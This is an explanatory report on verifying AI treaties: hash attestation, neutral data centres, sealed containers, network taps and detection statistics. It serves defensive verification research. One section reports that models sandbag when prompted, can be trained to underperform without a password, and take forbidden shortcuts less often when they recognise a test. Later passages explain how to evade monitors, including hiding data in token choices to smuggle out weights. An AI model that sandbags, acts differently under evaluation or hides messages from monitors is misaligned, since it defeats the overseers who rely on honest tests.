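Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a model's hashes at different points in its life. The deployed model could also run in an enclave that reports its hash, so inspectors could confirm that it is the model they tested. To link the model to its declared training run, inspectors could rerun part of that run and compare the resulting weights with those of the tested model. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this sort of proof was one to four years away.

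Exact comparison fails if a developer alters even a single weight, because the hash changes completely. Developers often adjust a model between its evaluation and its release, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that one model is a slightly modified version of another. The two governments would have to decide how much modification is acceptable. Even an approved change can affect the test result. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* can prove that a compressed model comes from a particular larger one, so that an auditor can test the smaller version. But the compressed Llama scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the version on the GPU, partly because of the compression. Unlike a company, State A would welcome a lower score, because it would make the model appear further from the threshold.

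These methods connect declared models with declared uses, so they do not reveal a model that State A trains in secret and uses only in its own laboratories. Scher and Thiergart say that intelligence services could often notice a much more capable model from its economic or military effects, but that AI development and cyber operations may be hard to detect. AI development is the use that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A capability certificate would therefore need support from another check, such as certified compute totals that leave too little capacity for an undeclared model.

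### Models that underperform or recognise the test

In the commercial trials, keeping the prompts secret helped prevent the developer from inflating its model's score. State A would want to lower its model's score, and it could do that without knowing the prompts. For example, it could train the model to do AI research badly unless the instructions contain a password. The enclave would then accurately attest to a score that understates the model's capability.

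A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because it could result from inability, a poor test or deliberate underperformance.

A model might also underperform without any instruction from its owner. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform when someone prompts them to, but in December 2025 had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. Also in December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten ways to detect underperformance.

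Since then, models have become harder to oversee. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

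Models have also become better at noticing tests, which matters if they behave differently when they do. Anthropic looked at models' internal activity during simulated situations and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider cannot correct the result for the effect.

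peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one case. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

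Chinese models show the same pattern. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months they had gone from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American models. The United States and China would therefore each face the problem in the other's models.

These findings mostly concern how models behave rather than how well they perform, so they do not show that any model has hidden an ability from a test of AI research. But if one sentence can change whether a model takes shortcuts, a test-maker can no longer assume that the model tries as hard during a test as it does elsewhere. An enclave may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested, because the lack of an outside connection and the fixed list of tasks are both clues.

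The test-maker could respond by briefly training the model on similar tasks inside the enclave, to bring out abilities it does not show at first, or by examining its internal activity, as Anthropic did. Scher and Thiergart agree that good evaluations may need such access. But both sides would have to approve the code in advance and decide what the test-maker may see, which is much more complicated for an open-ended investigation than for a list of questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust may be a better choice. Even then, they say, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out a very advanced system's full ability.

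### Why a score is not a distance

Even a genuine score from the right model would not show that State A is far from the threshold, because scores do not rise evenly as a model improves.

Suppose each of the 200 tasks has 50 steps, and a single mistake spoils the whole task. If the model makes a mistake on any given step with probability e, independently of the others, its chance of completing a task is:

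(1 − e)^50

The table shows what happens as developers repeatedly halve the error rate.

| Chance of a mistake on each step | Expected share of tasks completed | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 8% | 1 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 2 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 3 |
| 0.625% | 73% | 4, past the threshold |

A model in the lowest band would get the same certificate whether it needed three more halvings to pass the threshold or five. Real tasks are less tidy, since models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but the difficulty is general. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in the company's own assessments, listing among the limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

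The test-maker could make the bands more informative by including shorter tasks, on which weak models would score differently from one another. The governments would then have to agree on how success at 5-step tasks predicts success at 50-step tasks, and nobody could check that prediction near the threshold until some model had reached it.

Chance can also affect the result when a model is near the threshold. A model that would complete 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 7% chance of scoring above 60% on a set of 200. State A would then wrongly appear to have passed the threshold, so the agreement should allow a second test before the enclave releases a result.

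The same model can also become more useful after the test. Developers may find better instructions, add software tools or train the model a little further. A threshold based on today's methods could therefore overstate how far away State A is, even if it never trains a new model.

Finally, a capability band does not show how soon a state could reach the threshold. Two states might receive the same band although one has no new model planned and the other is halfway through a training run ten times as large as its last. State A could commit to saved copies of an unfinished model and submit them for testing every month, which would let the rival see whether the band was rising. But how quickly it could rise depends on State A's available computing power, which a capability test does not measure.

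## A neutral data centre, and computers whose location stays hidden

State A would want a certificate about compute as well as one about capability. It would also need a safe place to run the checks, because whoever hosts a secure enclave may be able to break into it. Harack and colleagues propose two systems, which nobody has built. One is a data centre that neither side controls alone. The other, for computers whose location is a military secret, uses sealed shipping containers that the owner can move anywhere.

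### How State A's records would pass through the centre

Harack and colleagues aim for "verifiable confidential computing", in which nobody else can tell what a state has computed, but the state can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this, so they approximate it with two data centres. State A does its real work in its own centre, and a neutral centre, in a third country or under an international body, only checks that work. Engineers from both sides inspect the hardware in both buildings and monitor it afterwards. Each building also has a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data should not be able to cross unnoticed.

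While State A's chips are working, enclaves or devices on the network cables produce hashes that commit State A to a record of the code, inputs and outputs. The rival receives the hashes, from which it cannot recover the data, and State A keeps the full records. Later the rival picks some of the hashes, and State A sends the matching records, encrypted, to the neutral centre. Computers there hash the records again to check whether State A has altered them, then run the agreed tests. Both sides have reviewed the test code, though the rival may hide some of the test content. Both governments learn the result, and the centre deletes the records.

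The two sides can negotiate how long to wait between the work and the check. The rival wants a short delay, to limit how long State A could cheat before anyone noticed. State A may want a long one, because old secrets are usually worth less.

The neutral centre would rely on enclaves, but the TEE.fail attack on enclaves would be harder to carry out there. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and neither government could get that without the other watching.

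To check the 10^27 claim, the test program would add up the operations in each training job and trace every saved model from the job that produced it to any job that resumed training it. If State A trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the program would find the same hash at the end of one job and the start of the next, and would count the two as one run if the agreement required it. An engineer who changed one weight between the stages would break the match, but the change is also a computation, so it should appear in the records.

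The program also has to know that the records are true, and the centre can test this by repeating short stretches of work chosen at random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the chance of catching at least one false record as:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the share of records that are false and k is the number checked. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 79% of what State A's 100,000 chips can do in a year. If State A disguised that run as other work, three samples drawn in proportion to chip time would expose it about 99% of the time, assuming that repeating the work always reveals a false record. With a million chips, the run would be only 8% of the year's work, and the centre would need 56 samples for the same chance of detection. The centre could therefore be far smaller than the data centres it checks.

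Because the tests use the actual data, they can be much more precise than estimates from electricity use or heat. But they cannot fully check work that used outside tools such as the internet, since information could enter or leave through those tools. State A might also get data past the digital perimeter by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where an inspector would expect only noise.

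The design protects what State A computes but does little to hide where the computing happens. The rival's engineers have to visit State A's own data centre to inspect the hardware, so they learn its address and may see how it is guarded.

### Assessors who send one bit

Harack and colleagues would let software make most of the judgments, because a computer's memory can be wiped and a person's cannot. The software may still find something it cannot interpret, such as two training jobs joined by an unusual edit that the agreement does not cover. Human assessors could then work inside the neutral centre. They would see only the records or summaries that State A had agreed to show them. For each judgment, an assessor would send both governments one bit indicating whether the material complies.

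How the bit would leave the building is an open question. Harack and colleagues mention flags that observers could watch from far outside. They also cite a milder precedent, in which Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine secret source code in tightly controlled rooms. Assessors would be most useful for small items, such as the plan for a computing job, because nobody can read through a training dataset that may run to petabytes.

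A one-bit verdict reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal a site's location. If State A covers ten million square kilometres, 24 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A corrupt assessor who knew where a site was could therefore encode its location in 24 verdicts. State A would have a good chance of noticing, since around half of those verdicts would probably report a violation, and it could challenge each one that did.

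Assessors' memories are a greater risk. Moderate controls could include a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. At the extreme, assessors might live and work for years in isolated premises that State A had checked. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases, but they would keep it as a last resort if an important agreement were about to collapse. Assessors could handle the most sensitive material early and then do less sensitive work while the travel limits lasted.

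Such restrictions may become more common in the AI industry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, finds that protecting a company's research insights from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and communication. Unlike third-party inspectors, those employees work for the organisation whose secrets they keep. A ban on later employment would not have prevented the debriefings of UN Iraq inspectors at Gateway, which took place while the inspectors were still doing the job. Preventing them would have required isolating the inspectors during their work.

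### Shared control and the right to destroy

Normally, nothing would enter or leave the neutral centre unless both sides agreed. But the host country could seize the building by force, so each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, without asking the other.

State A would lose little by using this right, because the centre holds only copies of its records. It could also abuse the right to stop a test it was about to fail. An agreement would have to record any such destruction as "we could not check" and let another centre repeat the test. Harack and colleagues suggest several centres in different countries, partly so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to close the only one.

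Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly begin immediately, but they say the main technical barriers are "security issues with no publicly-known robust solutions". Inspection by both sides makes those problems harder. Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would help keep attackers out, but both governments need to monitor the building continuously, and monitoring requires some signal to leave it. Since several of their proposals depend on a neutral centre, they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

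Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break them.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It concludes that a facility able to protect trained models against the most advanced states can be built today with proven technology, if the owner accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Security specialists call this level of protection Security Level 5, or SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it.

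This work makes the 2025 verdict partly out of date, but the facility RAND describes is meant to keep outsiders away from its owner's models. A neutral centre would answer to two parties, each of which would see the other as a likely attacker. It would also need to load new tests, which is awkward if the software is fixed. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that even the simpler facility works.

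A small, purpose-built centre does have an advantage over most of the industry, because security can be built in from the start. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that this is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and warns that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

Some engineers want to begin with a small demonstration. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, attended by about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations. Participants showed growing interest in building a small verification cluster, along with the network devices that would supply it with commitments. They also found possible conflicts between those devices and SL5 rules on encrypted traffic, and discussed workarounds. *Fingerprinting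 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, with Cankaya as lead author, specifies such a device in detail but leaves open how to monitor the verification facility itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published an alternative design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, in which confidential data never leave the prover's monitored site, even in encrypted form. Several different kinds of trusted computer repeat the sampled work, and their memory is then wiped. State A would probably prefer this arrangement, because no host country could seize its records. But State A's rival would have to trust machines on State A's soil, which is the problem a neutral site was meant to solve.

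### A sealed container at an unknown address

Armed forces may refuse any scheme that would reveal to a rival where all their chips are. For them, Harack and colleagues suggest a small data centre inside a standard shipping container. It would hold one or more "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. Shipping containers are common, easy to move, and do not need rare infrastructure that would reveal their location.

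Both sides would first inspect the hardware together in a joint facility, because if they inspected it separately, whichever side handled the container last could tamper with it. They would then seal the container and switch on its sensors, and State A could take it wherever it liked. From then on, the container would send signed messages to the rival showing that nobody had opened it and that its chips were following the rules. The chips, network switches and sensors could each have their own signing keys, so an intruder would have to defeat several systems without setting off an alarm in any of them.

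The messages would pass through State A's own network, which would disguise where they came from. State A could cut the connection, but the rival would notice. One possible rule would require State A to bring in a container for reinspection if it sent no messages for longer than an agreed time.

Data centres in containers already exist, but without the verification. According to TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container*, Palantir and its partner Armada have begun deploying containers with Nvidia's B300 chips in combat zones, where they can process battlefield intelligence without a permanent connection to the cloud. A verified container, by contrast, would have to stay in contact with the rival, and fighting or jamming might cut that contact just when the rival was most suspicious.

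### How the messages could reveal the location

A sensor that can detect an intruder may also detect events outside the container. Harack and colleagues give the example of a rival that sets off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and watches for the moment it appears in the container's data. The delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of the signal × (time of arrival − time of the event)

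Suppose vibrations travel through the ground at 6 km per second and reach the container after 50 seconds. The container must then be somewhere on a circle about 300 km from the source. Events at two other places would give two more circles, and the three would cross at the container. The rival might not need to cause the events itself, since natural earthquakes and local power failures could also leave traces in the data.

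State A could make the timestamps less precise. How much this helps depends on the speed of the signal:

| Precision of the timestamps | Uncertainty with ground vibrations | Uncertainty with an electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of a second | 6 metres | 300 km |
| One second | 6 km | 300,000 km |
| One minute | 360 km | 18 million km |

Rounding to the nearest second would therefore stop the rival from locating the container with a pulse, but not with an earthquake. Even with rounding to the minute, the rival could narrow down the position by combining data from many events.

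Harack and colleagues also propose shielding the container against sound and electromagnetic signals, and using less sensitive sensors. However, a sensor too crude to detect a distant earthquake may also miss someone carefully drilling through the container's wall. Another proposal is to have software analyse the sensor data confidentially and show the rival only the result. State A would first search the code for anything that might calculate a position. Harack and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to be perfect. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines how to protect existing data centres against similar leaks.

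The rival could also look for the computers without using the data. It knows where the joint inspection facility is, so it could use satellites to follow the lorries that take containers away. State A would need to mix the containers with ordinary freight or move them again under cover. Power and cooling could also draw attention to a container. If it held 500 chips that each used 700 watts, as Nvidia's H100 can, the chips alone would need 350 kilowatts.

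### What happens when a chip fails

Chips in a sealed container are hard to repair. If technicians open the container, the rival can no longer be sure what is inside, so State A has to return it to the joint facility for another inspection. Each trip takes the chips out of service and gives the rival another chance to follow them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a container with 500 chips would have a failure about every four days. State A would need 200 such containers for its 100,000 chips, and together they would have about 48 failures a day. A restart may fix many of these. But if every failure permanently disabled one chip, a container would lose about 16% of its chips in the first year.

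Harack and colleagues propose planning for a certain rate of failure, either by including spare capacity or by letting the container slow down gradually as parts fail. Federal Times' *The security solution found inside shipping containers* reports that some containerised data centres already stay sealed for their whole working lives, after which their owners retire them and wipe the servers. Spare capacity helps less in large training runs, where a single fault can interrupt thousands of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers another kind of hidden site, and starts from the view that it remains unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train frontier models.

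Harack and colleagues say the container idea will remain "highly speculative" until researchers study it further. They also doubt that armed forces would accept commitments to every byte their computers process, but say that data with much less detail could still reassure a rival.

Very little data might be enough to verify State A's claim. Suppose it put 30,000 of its chips in 60 containers and accounted fully for the other 70,000. Even if all 60 containers worked on one run, they would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP. For a claim about a single year, the rival would need to know only how many chips the containers held, and State A could switch off the sensors that might reveal their positions.

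This would change if State A had a million chips and put 300,000 of them in containers, because the containers together could reach the threshold in about 97 days. One container with 500 chips would still need about 158 years, so the rival would mainly want to know whether the containers were working together. A strict limit on how much data each container could send or receive might rule that out. Harack and colleagues note that running a finished model seems to need very little outside bandwidth. But if training across distant sites also becomes efficient, as they assume, the limit would have to be very tight.

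### Known development sites and hidden deployment

State A would not have to hide everything. In a footnote, Harack and colleagues describe two states that believe the balance of power between them depends on developing AI rather than on running it. The two could agree to do all major development in large data centres at well-known locations and to use the containers only for deployed systems, including military ones. Verification would then concentrate on the known sites. Such an agreement might also be easier to negotiate, because governments have historically been more willing to limit what they build in peacetime than how they use their weapons.

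State A would give up little secrecy at its largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that several research organisations already use satellite images to track construction and activity at such sites. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes specially designed AI campuses with their own power and transmission lines, under the heading "A New Class of Strategic Targets".

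How hidden computers affect the incentive to strike first depends on what the attacker wants. A rival that hoped to win a war by destroying State A's military AI would have less reason to attack, because some of the containers would probably survive. They would give State A a reserve somewhat like the superpowers' missile submarines, which were much harder to find than bases on land. The Washington Times (2026) reports that mobile data centres are becoming targets too, so this reserve might not survive a long war.

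A rival that wanted to stop State A from developing a decisive system would still know exactly where to strike. Harack and colleagues consider this useful, because a state that began to leave the agreement would put its development sites at risk. Hendrycks and Khoja might approve too, since they want AI projects to remain vulnerable. The surviving containers could help State A retaliate, which should make the rival more cautious. But if the rival believed State A was weeks away from a decisive advantage, it might accept the risk of retaliation. The split would therefore protect State A better against a disarming attack in a crisis than against the preventive sabotage it fears most. Harack and colleagues say only that it discourages first strikes "to some extent".

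The opposite approach is to hide almost no chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that would gather the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. Verification should be straightforward for large data centres, according to the paper, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The treaty would leave the rival with far fewer unseen chips to worry about, but State A would have almost no chips in reserve if the rival attacked.

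The split also depends on development and deployment staying separate. If a deployed model can do AI research, a fleet of containers running copies of it can carry out that research at a hidden location. That is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, and a cap on training compute would not prevent it. State A and its rival would need rules about what the hidden models may work on, and the containers would have to report much more than a chip count.

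The sealed containers also would not show that State A had no others. A state that learned to run computers unattended in secret places could build a second set without sensors, so the rival would still have to look for undeclared chips.

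## Network taps and hash commitments that avoid a trusted chip

The neutral data centre relies on enclaves, and the sealed containers rely on chips that sign their own messages. Both designs require two rival governments to trust the same electronics, which nobody has managed to arrange for warhead inspections. A 2026 MIRI working paper by Naci Cankaya proposes an alternative meant to remove that need. Each government trusts only its own computers, and simple glass parts let it check what the other government's computers send.

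Cankaya assumes that State A's government and all its companies collude to cheat, while the rival's government and companies collude to steal State A's models, code and training data. The equipment also has to suit existing data centres. Cankaya wants it to be ready within weeks or months, without newly designed chips, and to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

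### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in State A's data centre. The servers that run the model are inside a guarded perimeter, and every cable leaving the perimeter passes through a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The question enters through the tap, and the answer leaves through it a word or so at a time. The tap copies both without distinguishing them from the file transfers, engineers' login sessions and other customers' traffic in the same stream of bytes.

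The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. It cannot separate one question from the next, and nobody can reprogram it, so an attacker has very little to exploit. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, both governments store each hash and record when it arrived. State A also keeps the original traffic, or enough information to regenerate it, and writes a "manifest" that lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.

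Later, the rival challenges a random sample of the hashes, one of which covers the customer's question and answer. The challenge goes to a sealed room inside the same data centre. State A supplies the matching traffic, the relevant lines of the manifest, and whatever else is needed to repeat the work, such as the model's weights and the software versions. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers, including one that State A trusts, one that the rival trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

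Each cluster hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the stored hash. It then reassembles the question, runs the model on it and checks that it gets the same answer. It also applies the rules of the agreement, such as whether the model is on an approved list. The clusters compare their findings, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If every check passes, the result can be just the list of hashes checked. If a check fails, the result can identify the suspicious hashes without revealing the data behind them.

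If State A cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If repeating the work gives a different answer, State A may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement starts an investigation. State A could therefore block an unfavourable verdict by rigging its own cluster, but doing so would draw attention to itself. A rigged cluster could also leak information through deliberate disagreements, so the two sides need to agree how many disagreements they will tolerate. Cankaya leaves the form of an investigation to the negotiators.

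State A's records stay on its own site, but the rival's cluster processes them unencrypted, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. The room might hold as few as three racks of equipment, which guards can watch much more closely than an entire data centre.

Like the neutral centre, this design reveals where State A's computers are, because both sides have to install equipment on the site, inspect it at random, and monitor who enters and what they touch. The rival's sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but would send the rival only an alarm.

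### How each side checks the other's devices

The rival relies on the tap, so State A has to assume that someone has rigged it to steal data. State A protects itself with an *optical splitter*, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives State A a copy of everything the rival receives. State A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's. An inspector with a microscope can check that a splitter is only glass, whereas a modern chip may hide changes that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to find.

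The tap can also be fairly simple. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that inspectors could physically examine the tap's logic, because it only gathers evidence and leaves the complicated checks to other machines.

Even if the hashes match, a rigged tap could hide a message in slight variations in the light's wavelength or timing, which State A's comparison would miss. State A therefore puts its own repeater on the cable. The repeater turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends out in batches or at random times. This preserves the bits but removes the tap's variations in wavelength and timing.

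The rival now faces the risk that the repeater changes the hashes. Another splitter solves this by returning a copy of the re-sent signal to the tap, which compares the copy with the signal it originally sent. Each side can catch the other's tampering, and neither has to trust a device it did not supply.

Challenges must travel into the sealed room without anything coming back along the same cable. The cable carries light from a laser transmitter that has no light detector to a receiver that has no laser. State A can also attach splitters to check for light travelling back.

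Traffic between the data centre and the outside world needs another precaution. Network packets contain some numbers that are supposed to be unpredictable, partly to stop outsiders from hijacking connections. State A could smuggle out the results of secret work in these numbers if it chose them, and the rival could use them to send out State A's secrets if it did the choosing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway with built-in taps, for which the two sides choose the numbers jointly. Each side's device commits to a random number. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side's number is truly random. The gateway writes these results into the packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

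Re-running a model requires AI chips, which are far too complex to inspect. Cankaya's solution is to pair them with a small, simple computer that holds State A's claimed answer. This computer gives the AI chips the inputs but not the claimed answer, then compares the two answers. Chips rigged to approve false records cannot simply return the claimed answer, because they never receive it. This partly overcomes the limits of inspectable processors such as the 6502, because the simple computer only has to compare answers, and the chips that re-run the model do not have to be trusted.

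The comparison works only if repeating a computation gives exactly the same result. AI chips round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that State A can deal with this by recording the type of chip, the software, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, keeps changing while a model answers questions.

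### How many checks are enough

The rival cannot repeat all of State A's work, so it has to decide how many records to check. The formula is the one for the neutral centre. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose that 0.1% of State A's records are false and the rival checks 3,000. The chance that every check misses is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the rival has a 95% chance of catching State A. Cankaya gives the results for other numbers of checks:

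| Records checked | Chance of catching 0.1% false records | Largest false share that could plausibly escape (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so a site with a million chips needs no more checks than one with 10,000, although 0.1% of the larger site's work is a hundred times as much computing. Repeated audits also raise the chance of detection. If State A keeps cheating at the same rate and the rival audits a fresh sample of 3,000 records every day, State A has only about a 0.25% chance of going undetected for two days.

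But the formula counts records, not computing time. A secret training run could occupy thousands of chips for months and produce only a tiny share of the traffic past the tap. To catch it, the rival would have to sample in proportion to chip time, as in the earlier calculation for the neutral centre, or show that the declared work left no chips free. Cankaya proposes a simulation that compares the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. Monitoring training also requires either a perimeter large enough to contain the whole run or taps on the much faster cables between servers.

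The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a copy of the whole system and practise in secret until a method worked reliably. If State A found a way to pass a check on a false record, checking thousands more records would not help.

Cankaya expects State A to be a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a state will not cheat if:

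d × c > g

A state is deterred from cheating when its chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds its expected gain. Suppose State A values the gain at 20 and would lose 100 if its rival caught it. Any chance of detection above 20% is then enough to deter it, and about 225 checks would provide that if 0.1% of the records were false. Cankaya thinks several imperfect checks can replace one perfect barrier because a covert attacker loses if a single attempt fails, whereas a state that attacks openly can keep trying.

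State A's penalty for cheating depends on whether its rival believes a mismatched hash is due to fraud, since a bug or a cosmic ray can also cause one. If State A has an even chance of passing off a mismatch as a malfunction, its expected penalty halves and the required chance of detection in this example doubles to 40%. If the rival instead treats every bug as fraud, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to test the system for typical faults first, and wants the two sides to agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice.

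Checks cannot deter a government that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose by being caught, even if detection is certain. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence could let a government overwhelm its rivals, and a government that believed this might accept almost any punishment to get it. Checks could still help by catching the attempt early enough for a rival to stop it, which would reduce the expected gain. Their speed would then matter as much as their number.

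### What engineers have built

Nobody has built the whole system, but parts of it have commercial precedents. Deutsche Börse's exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. Researchers have also reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packets. According to Cankaya, however, nobody has made a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which a treaty would probably need.

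The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a design. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The paper cites faster hardware and software that already do similar jobs, so speed may not be the main obstacle. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts.

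Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that the hardware engineering company is building, with network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its method for re-running a model, called DiFR, allows small numerical differences instead of requiring an exact match. The startup Lucid Computing runs a related testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

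*Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo graded most of the 17 engineering tasks this approach needs as "not started" or "not on track". *Fides* tries out some of these tasks on simulated data. In its demonstration, a device hides a training step in otherwise permitted work, and the checks have about a 46% chance of catching it in any one round, rising above 99.7% over ten rounds. The testbed does not read traffic from real AI chips, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic more than the performance of real equipment.

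Engineers do not yet know whether splitters will work reliably on the fastest cables between AI servers, or exactly what traffic enters and leaves a large data centre. Cankaya also asks how to install and power the taps securely, since a power cable can carry signals too.

### What could still get past the taps

A perfect tap makes it hard for State A to get the results of secret work out of the perimeter, but does not stop it from running that work inside. State A's best way around this would be to hide the results in the model's normal answers. A model often picks among several plausible next words, and State A could steer those choices to encode a message. Inspectors can expose most of this by re-running the model, but they have to accept some mismatches because of small differences in rounding.

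*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape. If each of State A's 100,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be:

100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 20 million bits per second

At that rate, State A could smuggle out a model with a trillion one-byte weights in less than five days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy answering questions and that State A controls all the answers. But it shows that hiding data in answers is a much more serious problem than, for example, faking hardware failures, which the paper estimates could carry about a kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips.

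The best way to limit hidden messages in the output is to repeat the computation exactly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar architecture and states that the better a permitted computation can predict each outgoing token, the less room the token has for a hidden message. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, so this leak may shrink. The gateway does not limit hidden messages entering the data centre, because customers' questions can contain almost anything.

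Data can also leave through radio, sound and power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold these channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the same model would take more than 250 years, so State A could get only small results out this way.

### Wiping the memory

State A could also keep secret work running inside the perimeter for months. Periodic wiping would make this much harder. If inspectors could confirm that State A had erased every machine and reloaded only declared data, State A would lose any unfinished secret run unless it had already moved a copy outside.

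A machine can prove that it has erased its memory by showing that the memory is now full of other data. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method in which the rival sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to compute enough numbers to fill its memory. The rival then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a short deadline. If State A has kept some old data, it lacks room for some of the numbers and must recompute them or fetch them from another device before the deadline.

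The numbers have to be slow to recompute. Each is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so a machine that has discarded one must repeat a long chain of calculations to get it back. Amodo allowed one millisecond for an answer. Its processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, so Amodo arranged the numbers to make recovering one take at least 65,536 hashes.

This protection makes the memory slow to fill. The early numbers in each chain are too easy to recompute, so the machine has to calculate far more than it keeps. By one calculation, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours and required more than 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold. Splitting the memory into smaller sections and filling them in parallel made this much faster. From measurements on H200 hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes,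 not counting its disks. The company corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

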